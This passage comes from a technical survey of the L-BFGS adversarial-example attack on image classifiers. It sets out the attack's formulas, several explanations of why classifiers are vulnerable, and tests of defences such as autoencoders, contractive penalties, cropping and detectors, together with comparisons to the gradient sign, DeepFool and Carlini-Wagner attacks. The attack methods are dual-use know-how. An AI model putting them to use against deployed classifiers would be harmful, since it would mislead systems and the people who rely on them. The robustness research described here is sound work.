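To see how much this matters for Tabacof and Valle's result, suppose that the boundary is flat and the attack stops 1% of the perturbation's length beyond it. Noise with the same variance as the perturbation has a standard deviation along any one direction equal to the perturbation's length divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/28 of the length for an MNIST digit and 1/383 for an OverFeat photograph. The table shows the share of noisy copies that would keep their label, calculated from the normal distribution rather than measured in an experiment.

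| Image | Noise variance equal to the perturbation's | Noise variance 32 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST adversarial image | 61% | 52% |
| OverFeat adversarial image | 99.99% | 75% |
| Original digit or photograph | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

This simple model reproduces the main pattern, in which the originals are more stable than the adversarial images and the adversarial photographs are more stable than the adversarial digits. Tabacof and Valle take the lower stability of the adversarial images as a sign that their regions are less well behaved, but the attack would produce the same difference even if the boundary were perfectly flat, because it stops just past the boundary. A fairer comparison would start from adversarial images as far inside their region as the originals are inside theirs.

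Some of the experiment's results don't fit a flat boundary. With only two labels, zero-mean noise of any strength would move at most half of the copies back across a flat boundary, so the cases where every copy escaped must involve curved boundaries or other labels.

Tabacof and Valle also tried noise with the same distribution of values as the perturbation's pixels, which includes more extreme values than Gaussian noise. This noise changed OverFeat's labels more often than Gaussian noise of about the same variance, but on MNIST there was little difference between them. For a linear score that depends on many pixels, the two kinds of noise should have nearly the same effect, because a sum of many independent changes is approximately normal whatever their individual distribution.

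*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* puts the relation between noise and adversarial examples to more direct use. For a linear model, if noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes a fraction $p$ of an image's copies wrong, the distance to the boundary is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) illustrates, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error about 0.23 away. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, typical noise of this strength has a length of about 39. A photograph can therefore keep its label in 99% of noisy copies while an adversarial example lies less than a hundredth as far away as those copies. The experiments compared this prediction with estimated distances for neural networks, and most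 test images came close to it.

Szegedy's team was right that random sampling rarely finds the closest adversarial examples. But these examples need not occupy tiny pockets, because a region that begins near an image and extends far away from it would be just as hard to find.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. Many networks are built from nearly linear layers because this makes them easier to train.

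On this view, adversarial examples form broad regions, and any sufficiently large perturbation in roughly the right direction works. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the sign of its gradient and found that the logits changed almost linearly. The wrong labels remained stable over a wide range, whereas they would have appeared and disappeared if adversarial examples lay in small pockets.

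Szegedy's results support part of this argument. Fooling the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two sigmoid networks. Adversarial examples this close to the original inputs therefore don't require depth or extreme nonlinearity.

The linear explanation also fits the transfer of adversarial examples between models. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task resemble a common linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions. They tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. When a linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for a radial basis function (RBF)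 network, which responds only to inputs near learned centres, was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the linear explanation doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

Tabacof and Valle doubt the explanation because their linear classifier seemed no easier to fool than their convolutional network. They call the linear classifier more robust based on their noise tests, but the attack needed smaller changes to the images to fool it. The average standard deviation of the perturbation was 18.3 levels for the linear classifier and 23.0 for the convolutional network, which weakens their objection considerably.

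A better objection is that having many pixels is not enough by itself. Suppose we replace each pixel in an image with four identical copies and divide its weight equally among them. A change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel still raises the score by the same amount as before. The weights must also be sensitive to changes that matter little for telling real images apart.

Tanay and Griffin, as summarised in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), argue that adversarial examples arise because decision boundaries tilt and pass close to the data in directions along which real images hardly vary. They argue that linearity alone is not enough to cause them. The tilt has little effect on test accuracy, but it means that a small change can move an image across the boundary. Szegedy's linear classifiers are consistent with this explanation. Weight decay tends to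 reduce the weights most in directions where the training images vary little, and raising its strength $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to 1 more than doubled the average distortion. It also tripled the training error, so weight decay this strong reduced useful weights too.

### Imitating another image's internal representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, used L-BFGS-B for a more ambitious attack. Instead of choosing a label, they chose a second photograph, the guide, and changed the original so that the network's internal response to it resembled its response to the guide. If $\phi_k(x)$ stands for the numbers that layer $k$ produces for an image $x$, and $x_g$ is the guide, the problem is

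$$\text{minimise } \|\phi_k(x+r) - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty < \delta$$

The limit $\delta$ was usually 10 grey levels out of 255. Because this limit applies to each pixel separately, L-BFGS-B can handle it as a box around the original image. The attack has no penalty on distance, so it needs no search for a constant. But it does not look for the smallest perturbation, and it allows an RMS distortion of up to six times AlexNet's average.

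The first test used 100 pairs of photographs and a late, 4,096-output layer of Caffenet, a network similar to AlexNet. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the original's, although the label played no part in the optimisation. In separate measurements at this limit, the average distance to the guide's representation fell to 12% of its starting value. People could not see the guide in the altered image.

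On average, 54% of these images also fooled other networks, but usually not into giving the guide's label, so a targeted attack may not keep its target on another network. Szegedy's transfer figures don't show whether the target carried over, because they count any wrong label.

Sabour and colleagues then compared their images with ones from an attack like Szegedy's, which targets a label. In the network's internal representations, their own images lay among natural photographs from the guide's class, close to their nearest neighbours. Images from the label attack typically did not, even though the network gave them the target label. This offers some support for the idea that the L-BFGS attack reaches improbable regions, at least inside the network. It also shows that adversarial images need not be unusual in this way.

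To test the linear explanation, the team replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original image and solved the same problem. The distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its starting value. With the full network and a large enough limit, it fell to 50% or less for all but the earliest layers. Linearity therefore seems insufficient to explain this attack. The test is weaker evidence about the L-BFGS attack, because imitating thousands of internal values is much more demanding than making one logit the largest.

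The effect does not require training either. With random orthonormal weights, the average distance in the same late layer also fell to 12%, so the architecture may be part of the cause. The attack was less reliable on low-resolution images and handwritten digits. For some of these, the team had to raise the limit so far that traces of the guide became visible.

### Current explanations

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. According to one group of theories, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the small subset of possible images that resemble real data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes that this cannot be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the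 manifold. It proposes that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis instead point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions and changing one also affects others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues show in synthetic settings that this interference is enough to make a model vulnerable. They also find that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain the transfer that Szegedy's team saw between the two halves of MNIST.

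The evidence for larger networks is less direct. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition, so the result does not establish that superposition causes the network's adversarial examples.

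## Tests of defences with the L-BFGS attack

From 2014 on, anyone who proposed a defence needed adversarial examples to test it, and the L-BFGS attack was the obvious source. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, it was the first attack on deep image classifiers. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) still knew of only two algorithms in the literature, the L-BFGS attack and a quick attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.

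The attack also hardly ever failed on an undefended network. Szegedy and colleagues had succeeded on every image they tried. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, tried faster attacks but kept L-BFGS as their main one, because the others did not fool the network on 100% of the images or with more than 90% confidence. (Such high confidence means that Li and Li were not looking for the nearest adversarial example. At the boundary the target label ties with another label, so its probability is at most one half.)

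Testers could choose any target label, including one quite unlike the correct label, and could judge a defence by how much it raised the attack's average distortion. Gu and Rigazio defined their goal as raising this distortion, reasoning that some perturbation will always fool a network, so a defence can only make the smallest one more noticeable.

### Training on a changing pool of adversarial examples

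Szegedy and colleagues proposed the first defence themselves, although they mainly hoped it would improve accuracy. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with newly generated ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. They compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique that retrains a model on the examples it gets most wrong.

A 100-100-10 network trained this way, with weight decay, had a test error below 1.2% on MNIST. Weight decay alone gave 1.6%, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave about 1.3%. With 10,000 test digits, the standard error of these rates is about 0.11 percentage points, so chance could explain the advantage over dropout but probably not the advantage over weight decay alone.

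These are error rates on unaltered digits, so they don't measure robustness. The team gives no distortion for the retrained network, and so no evidence that it was harder to attack. The training helped only when the team perturbed the outputs of each layer and used the perturbed outputs to train the layers above, with a separate pool for each layer. Perturbing the higher layers seemed much more useful than perturbing the image. But a perturbed hidden layer may not correspond to any valid image, so learning to tolerate one doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in pixels.

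Serban and colleagues consider L-BFGS so slow that training on its examples is almost impossible for large datasets. As calculated earlier, a search with a fine tolerance can take up to 4,350 solver iterations per image. At that rate, attacking every training image once would take about as much computation as 4,350 ordinary passes through the training set. Training would also require new examples for the pool as the network changed. Adversarial training became practical only with the faster gradient sign attack.

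### Removing the perturbation

Gu and Rigazio were the first to use the attack to compare several defences. They trained four networks on MNIST: two fully connected ones with 100 and 200 units per hidden layer, a classifier on top of an autoencoder, and a convolutional network. For each network, they chose the single constant $c$ that gave the shortest perturbations on average while still causing an error rate above 99%.

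A shared constant saves a great deal of computation but makes the distortions larger than necessary, because the constant has to be small enough for the hardest images. In the first two-pixel example, with the plain length, the best constant was 2.5 and the distance was 0.200. If a harder image in the same dataset required $c = 1$, the distance for the easy image would rise to 0.477.

Gu and Rigazio first tried to counter the adversarial images with Gaussian noise, averaging the network's predictions over 20 noisy runs. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in the input and hidden layers, the convolutional network recovered the correct label for more than 35% of them, with a small loss of accuracy. Blurring worked better. For the 100-100-10 network, a blur five pixels wide reduced the error rate on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 43.5% but raised it on unaltered digits from 1.8% to 2.6%. A blur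 eleven pixels wide did worse, with error rates of 62.8% on adversarial digits and 11.3% on unaltered ones. Since blurring removes fine detail, Gu and Rigazio concluded that the perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies.

They then trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave unaltered digits alone. On new adversarial digits made for the same network as its training examples, it reduced the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.7%. On digits made for the other networks, the error rate was at most 9.2%. It recovered at least 90% of the adversarial errors in every combination. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise reduced the error rate to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

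### Replaying old examples and attacking afresh

In all these tests, the attack targeted only the classifier, and the defence then received the finished images. But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer neural network, and back-propagation can compute gradients through all of it. Gu and Rigazio therefore ran the attack again on the combined network. The table gives the average distortions. Its last column is for the Deep Contractive Network, a different defence explained below.

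| Network | Undefended | With autoencoder | Deep Contractive Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| 200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder classifier, 400-10 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

With the autoencoder in place, the new perturbations were 41% to 60% smaller than the old ones. The autoencoder had removed nearly all the old adversarial examples, but it had apparently made the system easier to fool. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots of its own because it had learned to reconstruct digits without using their labels.

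Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, later named the attackers in the two kinds of test. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the unprotected model without knowing there is a defence. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the defence and its parameters, and attacks the model and defence together. They also describe a limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the type of defence and how it was trained, and who trains a copy to attack in the hope that the examples transfer to the original. Failing the zero-knowledge test is enough reason to reject a defence, but the test covers only the weakest of the three adversaries.

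A test that replays old adversarial examples is especially easy for a defence to pass when the examples come from the L-BFGS attack, because the shortest perturbation ends right at the decision boundary. In the first two-pixel example, the attack moved the image from $(0.4, 0.3)$ to $(0.52, 0.46)$, where the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.4$ is exactly zero. Suppose a defence only changes the 3.4 to 3.45. The old adversarial image now has a score of $-0.05$ and fails, as would every other shortest perturbation made for the old classifier. The defence therefore passes the replay test perfectly, even though a fresh attack succeeds at a distance of 0.21 instead of 0.20.

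### The Deep Contractive Network

After the failure of the autoencoder, Gu and Rigazio concluded that a network has to learn robustness as part of its training for the classification task. Ideally, training would penalise the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so that the outputs hardly change near a training image. Because this takes too much computation, they penalised each layer separately. For a network with $H$ hidden layers, the training objective is

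$$\sum_{i} \left( L(t^{(i)}, y^{(i)}) + \sum_{j=1}^{H+1} \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j^{(i)}}{\partial h_{j-1}^{(i)}} \right\|^2 \right)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss for training image $i$, with output $y$ and correct answer $t$. The vector $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, $h_0$ is the image, and $\lambda_j$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives.

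For a layer that computes $\max(0, Wh + b)$, the derivatives are the weights of the units that are active for a given image, and zero for the others. The penalty on such a layer is therefore a kind of weight decay that applies only to active units. It resembles the penalty on Lipschitz bounds that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, but it limits each layer's sensitivity at the training images rather than at all possible inputs.

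The penalty raised the average distortion by 27% for the 100-100-10 network, 17% for the 200-200-10 network, 8% for the autoencoder classifier and 12% for the convolutional network. It also raised the test error slightly, from 1.8% to 2.3% for the 100-100-10 network and from 0.9% to 1.2% for the convolutional network.

A simpler method, training with Gaussian noise, achieved much of this gain. When Gu and Rigazio trained the 200-200-10 network with noise in every layer and no penalty, its distortion rose from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty. The test error was 2.0% in both cases. Combining the penalty with noise in the input gave a distortion of 0.108 and a test error of 2.2%.

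### What a rise of 8% to 27% shows

Gu and Rigazio tested the contractive network more rigorously than they had tested the autoencoder in the replay experiments, by making new adversarial examples for each trained network. The attack still succeeded on 100% of the digits, so the contractive network made it slightly more difficult at most.

Even that is uncertain, because these distortions are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The smaller perturbations for the autoencoder proved that the combined network had adversarial examples that close, but the larger ones for the contractive network may only mean that the attack was worse at finding the nearest one.

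Such errors are large enough to matter here, since exact searches by Carlini, Katz and colleagues showed that even a stronger attack overestimated the minimum distortion by roughly a tenth. Gu and Rigazio introduced another error by using the same constant for every digit. If the penalty made only the hardest digits harder to attack, the constant would have to fall, and the reported distortion would rise for every digit.

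Differences between implementations of the attack can change the measured distortion more than a defence does. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a new PyTorch implementation, which gave an average distortion of 0.089 for 900 digits on a 200-200-10 network. Szegedy and colleagues had reported 0.065 for a network of that size. The new figure is 37% higher with no defence on either network, though the networks may have differed in other ways. Distortions are therefore useful mainly for comparing networks within one paper, where the same program attacked them all.

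Taken at face value, the distortion for the 100-100-10 network rises from 21 to 27 grey levels, or from 2.4 to 3.0 in L2 distance. Gu and Rigazio call the new distortions significantly higher, but they did not test whether viewers found the perturbations more noticeable. Carlini and Wagner judged such increases more strictly. One detector they studied raised the average L2 distance of a new attack from 2.05 to 2.26, or 10%, which they described as almost no increase in robustness. Another detector, tested on colour images, raised the distance by 34%, but they considered the detector completely defeated because the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

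### Cropping the image

Luo and colleagues tested foveation, a defence that applies the network to one region of a photograph instead of the whole and needs no retraining. It is named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. Networks trained on ImageNet have learned to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping does little to hinder recognition. The perturbation is fitted to the original position of every pixel, so it loses much of its effect when cropping shifts and enlarges it.

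The team called their attack BFGS and credited it to Szegedy and colleagues, but unlike the original, it was untargeted, minimised the sum of the absolute changes instead of the L2 distance, and used a fixed constant of $10^{-6}$. The team then rescaled each perturbation to the smallest size that still worked. An attack succeeded when the correct label was no longer among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The table gives the top-five accuracy, in per cent, before and after cropping to the object.

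| Network | Unaltered | Smallest perturbation | Smallest, cropped | Fixed size | Fixed size, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 54.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 | 16.2 | 59.7 |
| VGG | 85.4 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

With the smallest perturbations, cropping brought the accuracy of all three networks nearly back to normal. But these crops used boxes that people had drawn around the objects, and such boxes would not be available in practice. When a program chose three regions likely to attract attention, AlexNet's accuracy was 70.8%.

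In the last two columns, every photograph received a perturbation with the same average change of 5.3 grey levels per pixel, well below the 15 at which Luo and colleagues judged that such changes become visible. The old perturbations were again made without regard to the crop, but this time AlexNet's accuracy after cropping was only 54.0%. The almost complete recovery in the first test therefore depended partly on using perturbations that were only just large enough to fool the network.

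Luo and colleagues also attacked the cropped photographs directly, which reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 81.9% to 1.8%. Cropping again with a slight shift restored the accuracy to 76.8%, and putting the altered object back into the full photograph restored it to 75.1%. They considered re-cropping better than retraining in one respect, because a system can choose a new crop during use, when it cannot retrain itself.

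This argument assumes that the attacker prepares for only one crop. An attacker who expects several could use the same solver, with more computation, to minimise the average loss over all of them. Luo and colleagues did not try this. They estimate in their main text that BFGS perturbations had to be about 5 times as large to fool the network after cropping, but their table gives factors from 8 to 26. In early 2018 the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* noted that foveation had not yet been shown to work against stronger attacks.

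### Detecting unusual filter responses

Li and Li wanted to recognise adversarial photographs and refuse to classify them. They made 4,000 with L-BFGS and compared the responses they produced inside VGG-16, a deep network that classifies photographs, with the responses to ordinary images. Along the directions in which ordinary responses vary least, the responses to some adversarial photographs were five or ten standard deviations from the average. A detector based on these directions was more than 99% accurate, but they abandoned it because the directions contributed almost nothing to the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the deviations without losing the wrong label.

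The final detector uses the convolutional layers. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, and the detector summarises the grid by its extreme values, its quartiles and an average from a principal component analysis. Support vector machines then use these summaries to classify the photograph, one layer at a time. Each machine accepts the photographs it classifies as normal with high confidence and passes the rest to the next.

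Li and Li trained the detector on half of the adversarial photographs and tested it on the other half, together with ordinary ones. It was 83.4% accurate for AlexNet and 90.7% for VGG-16. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square raised the top-five accuracy on adversarial photographs from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the originals.

They expected the detector to resist gradient-based attacks because they believed its statistics had no usable gradient, which is doubtful. The maximum of a list changes at a definite rate as its largest entry changes, and a quartile does the same as the entries that determine it change. Max-pooling also takes a maximum, and L-BFGS easily attacks networks that use it, including AlexNet and VGG-16.

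Carlini and Wagner found that the detector performed poorly even against their own attack, which was not designed to evade it. They rebuilt the detector for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and trained it on examples from this attack. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of the adversarial images but also flagged 37% of the normal ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and flagged 40%, which is not much better than guessing. The complete detector wrongly flagged 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

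The comparison is imperfect because Carlini and Wagner changed the images and the networks as well as the attack. Li and Li had also obtained good results on photographs against the DeepFool attack, after retraining the detector on DeepFool examples. But a detector that fails on two simpler datasets, against an attacker who is not trying to evade it, has at best learned something specific to its original setting. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied, and warned that testing a defence with weak attacks gives a biased view of it.

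### Later attempts to clean the image

Replay tests continued after the autoencoder experiment. In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to remove perturbations, together with a second network to distinguish the cleaned images from real ones. They trained the generator on gradient sign examples, so the L-BFGS examples, made with Foolbox's default settings, tested whether it worked against an attack it had not been trained on. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

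| Dataset | L-BFGS examples, undefended | L-BFGS examples, cleaned | Unaltered images, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 19.9 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet | 93.3 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

The last column comes from different classifiers, so it is only a rough guide. The undefended error rates are slightly below the 100% the attack was known for, perhaps because of the default settings.

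Shen and colleagues said they were defending against attackers with complete access to the classifier, but the attacks in their tests did not take the generator into account. They also had to store the adversarial images as decimal numbers, because rounding them to 256 grey levels seriously degraded them. Examples that fragile are a poor test of a program designed to clean images. Within months, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that an existing, unmodified attack defeated APE-GAN every time.

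Pixel Deflection, a defence for ImageNet classifiers, replaces randomly chosen pixels with others from a small window around them and then smooths the picture. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), the L-BFGS attack reduced accuracy to 11.6% on photographs that the network had originally classified correctly. The defence restored it to 90.3%, or 93.6% when the network combined its predictions for ten randomly altered copies of each photograph.

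The other attacks in the same test suggest that these figures mean little. Carlini and Wagner's attack did the most damage to the undefended network, leaving its accuracy at 5.2%, but the defence raised this to 93.1%. The cruder gradient sign attack left accuracy at 19.2%, and the defence raised this to only 79.7%. An attack that makes the smallest possible change is good at fooling the network it was made for, but its effects are also easier to undo.

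*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) then describes an attack on the whole system. Pixel replacement has no useful gradient, so the attack used an approximation for that step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. A targeted version succeeded 97% of the time, even though an attempt counted as a success only if the system gave the chosen label in nine out of ten random runs.

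The L-BFGS attack was still in use at the end of 2018. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) ran the targeted attack directly on the defended network instead of replaying existing adversarial examples. This network is built from radial basis functions and can reject an image instead of labelling it. It was much less confident about the adversarial examples than about the originals, whereas an ordinary convolutional network was not. The defence could use this drop in confidence to reject adversarial examples. But the attack's objective favours a small perturbation and does not require high confidence, so an attacker who had to avoid rejection would need to add that requirement to the objective.

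## Comparisons with later attacks

The first widely used alternative to the L-BFGS attack appeared a year after it, and two of its three authors, Goodfellow and Szegedy, had also worked on the original paper. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the correct label's loss once. It then changes every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$r = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

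If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation with an L∞ distance of at most $\varepsilon$ would raise it more. In the first two-pixel example, the method reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.143$, where the L2 distance is 0.202, almost the same as the 0.200 of the nearest image.

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass, while an L-BFGS search can take thousands. However, it does not search for the smallest change that fools the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, which fooled a linear softmax classifier on 99.9% of the test digits and a maxout network on 89.4%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, about four times the average that Szegedy's team needed for a small MNIST network. Goodfellow's team considered this acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can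 still read the digits.

A single step also often fails to reach a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner gave the single-step method a random target and searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked. It reached the target for 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet photographs. An iterative version, which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit, succeeded for at least 99% of the images in each dataset.

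### Adversarial training becomes affordable

The speed mattered most for training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its adversarial version, and made new adversarial versions at every step. The backward pass for the original image can produce the pixel gradient along with the weight gradients, so each step takes only about twice the computation of ordinary training.

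With adversarial training, a maxout network with 1,600 units per layer had an average test error of 0.78% on MNIST, compared with 1.14% without it. Its error rate on new gradient sign examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. The error rate on adversarial examples was still 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted $\varepsilon$ at each pixel.

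### Linearising the network repeatedly

Like the L-BFGS attack, DeepFool looks for a short perturbation, but it doesn't use a penalty constant. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image and moves to the nearest point where the approximation's label changes. The earlier formula for a linear classifier gives the step, with the gradients at the current image in place of the weights. DeepFool repeats this until the network's own label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image is across the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

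DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it never corrects a step that was too long. Suppose the score at a distance $d$ along the search direction is $d^2 + d - 1$. At the original image the score is $-1$ and the slope is 1, so the first step has length 1. The score there is positive, so DeepFool stops, although the boundary, where the score is zero, is at about $d = 0.618$.

The DeepFool paper compared its attack with the L-BFGS attack on four networks. The table shows the average length of the perturbation relative to the image, and the time per image on a 2015 laptop. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and Network in Network is a deeper one.

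| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Gradient sign | DeepFool time | L-BFGS time | Gradient sign time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | over 4 s | 0.02 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.05 s | over 2 s | 0.01 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.1 s | over 50 s | 0.18 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.22 s | over 7 s | 0.05 s |

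DeepFool was at least 30 times as fast as L-BFGS on every network tested. It is much less certain that DeepFool finds smaller perturbations. The L-BFGS perturbations were 4% to 30% longer, but L-BFGS needs a target label while DeepFool accepts any wrong one, and the DeepFool paper does not include how the targets were chosen. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiments, perturbations that reached a random label were 29% longer than those that reached the easiest one, so the choice of target could account for the whole difference on MNIST.

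The comparison also makes the gradient sign method look worse than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team used one $\varepsilon$ for each dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. The method is also designed to keep the L∞ distance small, although for a linear model with normally distributed weights this makes the L2 distance only about 25% larger. In L∞ distance, the team found that the gradient sign changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three to five times in L2 distance.

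### Counting the examples that L-BFGS missed

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) directly tested the L-BFGS attack as a measure of robustness. It compared the number of test digits for which L-BFGS found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 20 grey levels with the number from its own method.

Their method uses the fact that a network built from units of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$ is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off for a given image, and as long as none of them switches, the network is a linear function. The method keeps every unit as it is for the original image and looks for the nearest image that gets the second most probable label under that restriction. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly. Solving it with every constraint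 from the start took more than two minutes per digit. Starting with only the equations and adding inequalities when a solution violated them reduced this to about 1.5 seconds, the same as for L-BFGS.

On a LeNet with 99.08% accuracy, the linear program found adversarial examples within the limit for 7.15% of the 10,000 test digits, L-BFGS found them for 1.32%, and the gradient sign method found one example. Every example found is real, so the highest count is closest to the true number, although the linear program can also miss examples outside the region it searches.

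Some of the gap comes from the choice of distance. Bastani and colleagues describe Szegedy's attack as minimising the L∞ norm, but they ran Tabacof and Valle's program, which minimises the L2 norm. The perturbation with the smallest L2 norm can easily change one pixel by more than 20 levels, even when one with a slightly larger L2 norm would not. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the L-BFGS attack to estimate L∞ robustness, but weaker evidence that the attack misses adversarial examples that are close in L2 distance.

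A second difference, the margin each method had to reach, favoured L-BFGS. Rounding pixels to whole grey levels can undo an adversarial example that lies just past the boundary, so the team required the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin. They set it to 3.0 for the linear program when making training examples, but to 0.15 for L-BFGS, because L-BFGS found far fewer examples with a larger margin.

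### Testing with the attack used in training

Bastani and colleagues used the two methods to examine a common test of defences, in which researchers trained a network on adversarial examples from one attack, ran the same attack again, and reported that it succeeded less often. The network might have learned to resist only that attack. This objection applies to Goodfellow's figure of 17.9%, since both the training and the test examples came from the gradient sign method.

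To check this, Bastani and colleagues retrained one copy of LeNet on examples from each method for two rounds, then measured the original and both copies with both methods. The table gives the percentage of test digits with an adversarial example within the limit.

| Network | Measured with L-BFGS | Measured with the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32 | 7.15 |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99 | 6.97 |
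| Retrained on linear program examples | 1.12 | 5.03 |

Retraining on L-BFGS examples seemed to remove a quarter of the adversarial examples when measured with L-BFGS, but the linear program still found nearly as many as before. Its figure fell from 7.15% to 6.97%, a difference of only 18 images of digits, which could easily be chance. Retraining on the linear program's examples reduced the counts from both methods. However, those examples had a larger margin, so they lay further past the boundary, which may explain part of their benefit.

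Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar problem with the gradient sign method. They retrained Network in Network on adversarial examples from that method and tracked the network's robustness over time with both the gradient sign method and DeepFool. The gradient sign method made the improvement look larger than DeepFool did, and it did not show an initial loss of robustness.

Moosavi-Dezfooli's team also found that retraining on gradient sign examples could make a network less robust. It raised LeNet's test error on MNIST from 1% to 4.4%, whereas retraining on DeepFool examples lowered it to 0.8%. This does not contradict Goodfellow's results, because the team used a different procedure, in which they continued training a finished network on perturbed images alone. They attributed the harm to the size of the gradient sign perturbations, and supported this by showing that DeepFool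 examples helped less when their perturbations were made two or three times as long. But they measured robustness with DeepFool, so their figures for training on DeepFool examples have the same weakness as Goodfellow's.

### New parts for the penalty form

Carlini and Wagner kept Szegedy's penalty form and the search for its constant, but changed almost everything else.

| Part | L-BFGS attack | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack |
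|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy for the target label | Gap between the largest other logit and the target's |
| Valid pixels | Bounds in the solver | Change of variables |
| Solver | L-BFGS-B | Adam |
| Iterations per constant | Up to 150 in Tabacof and Valle's version | 10,000 |
| Constants tried | Depends on the tolerance, often about 29 | 20 |

The new loss for a target label $l$ is

$$f(x+r) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne l} z_i - z_l,\ 0\Big)$$

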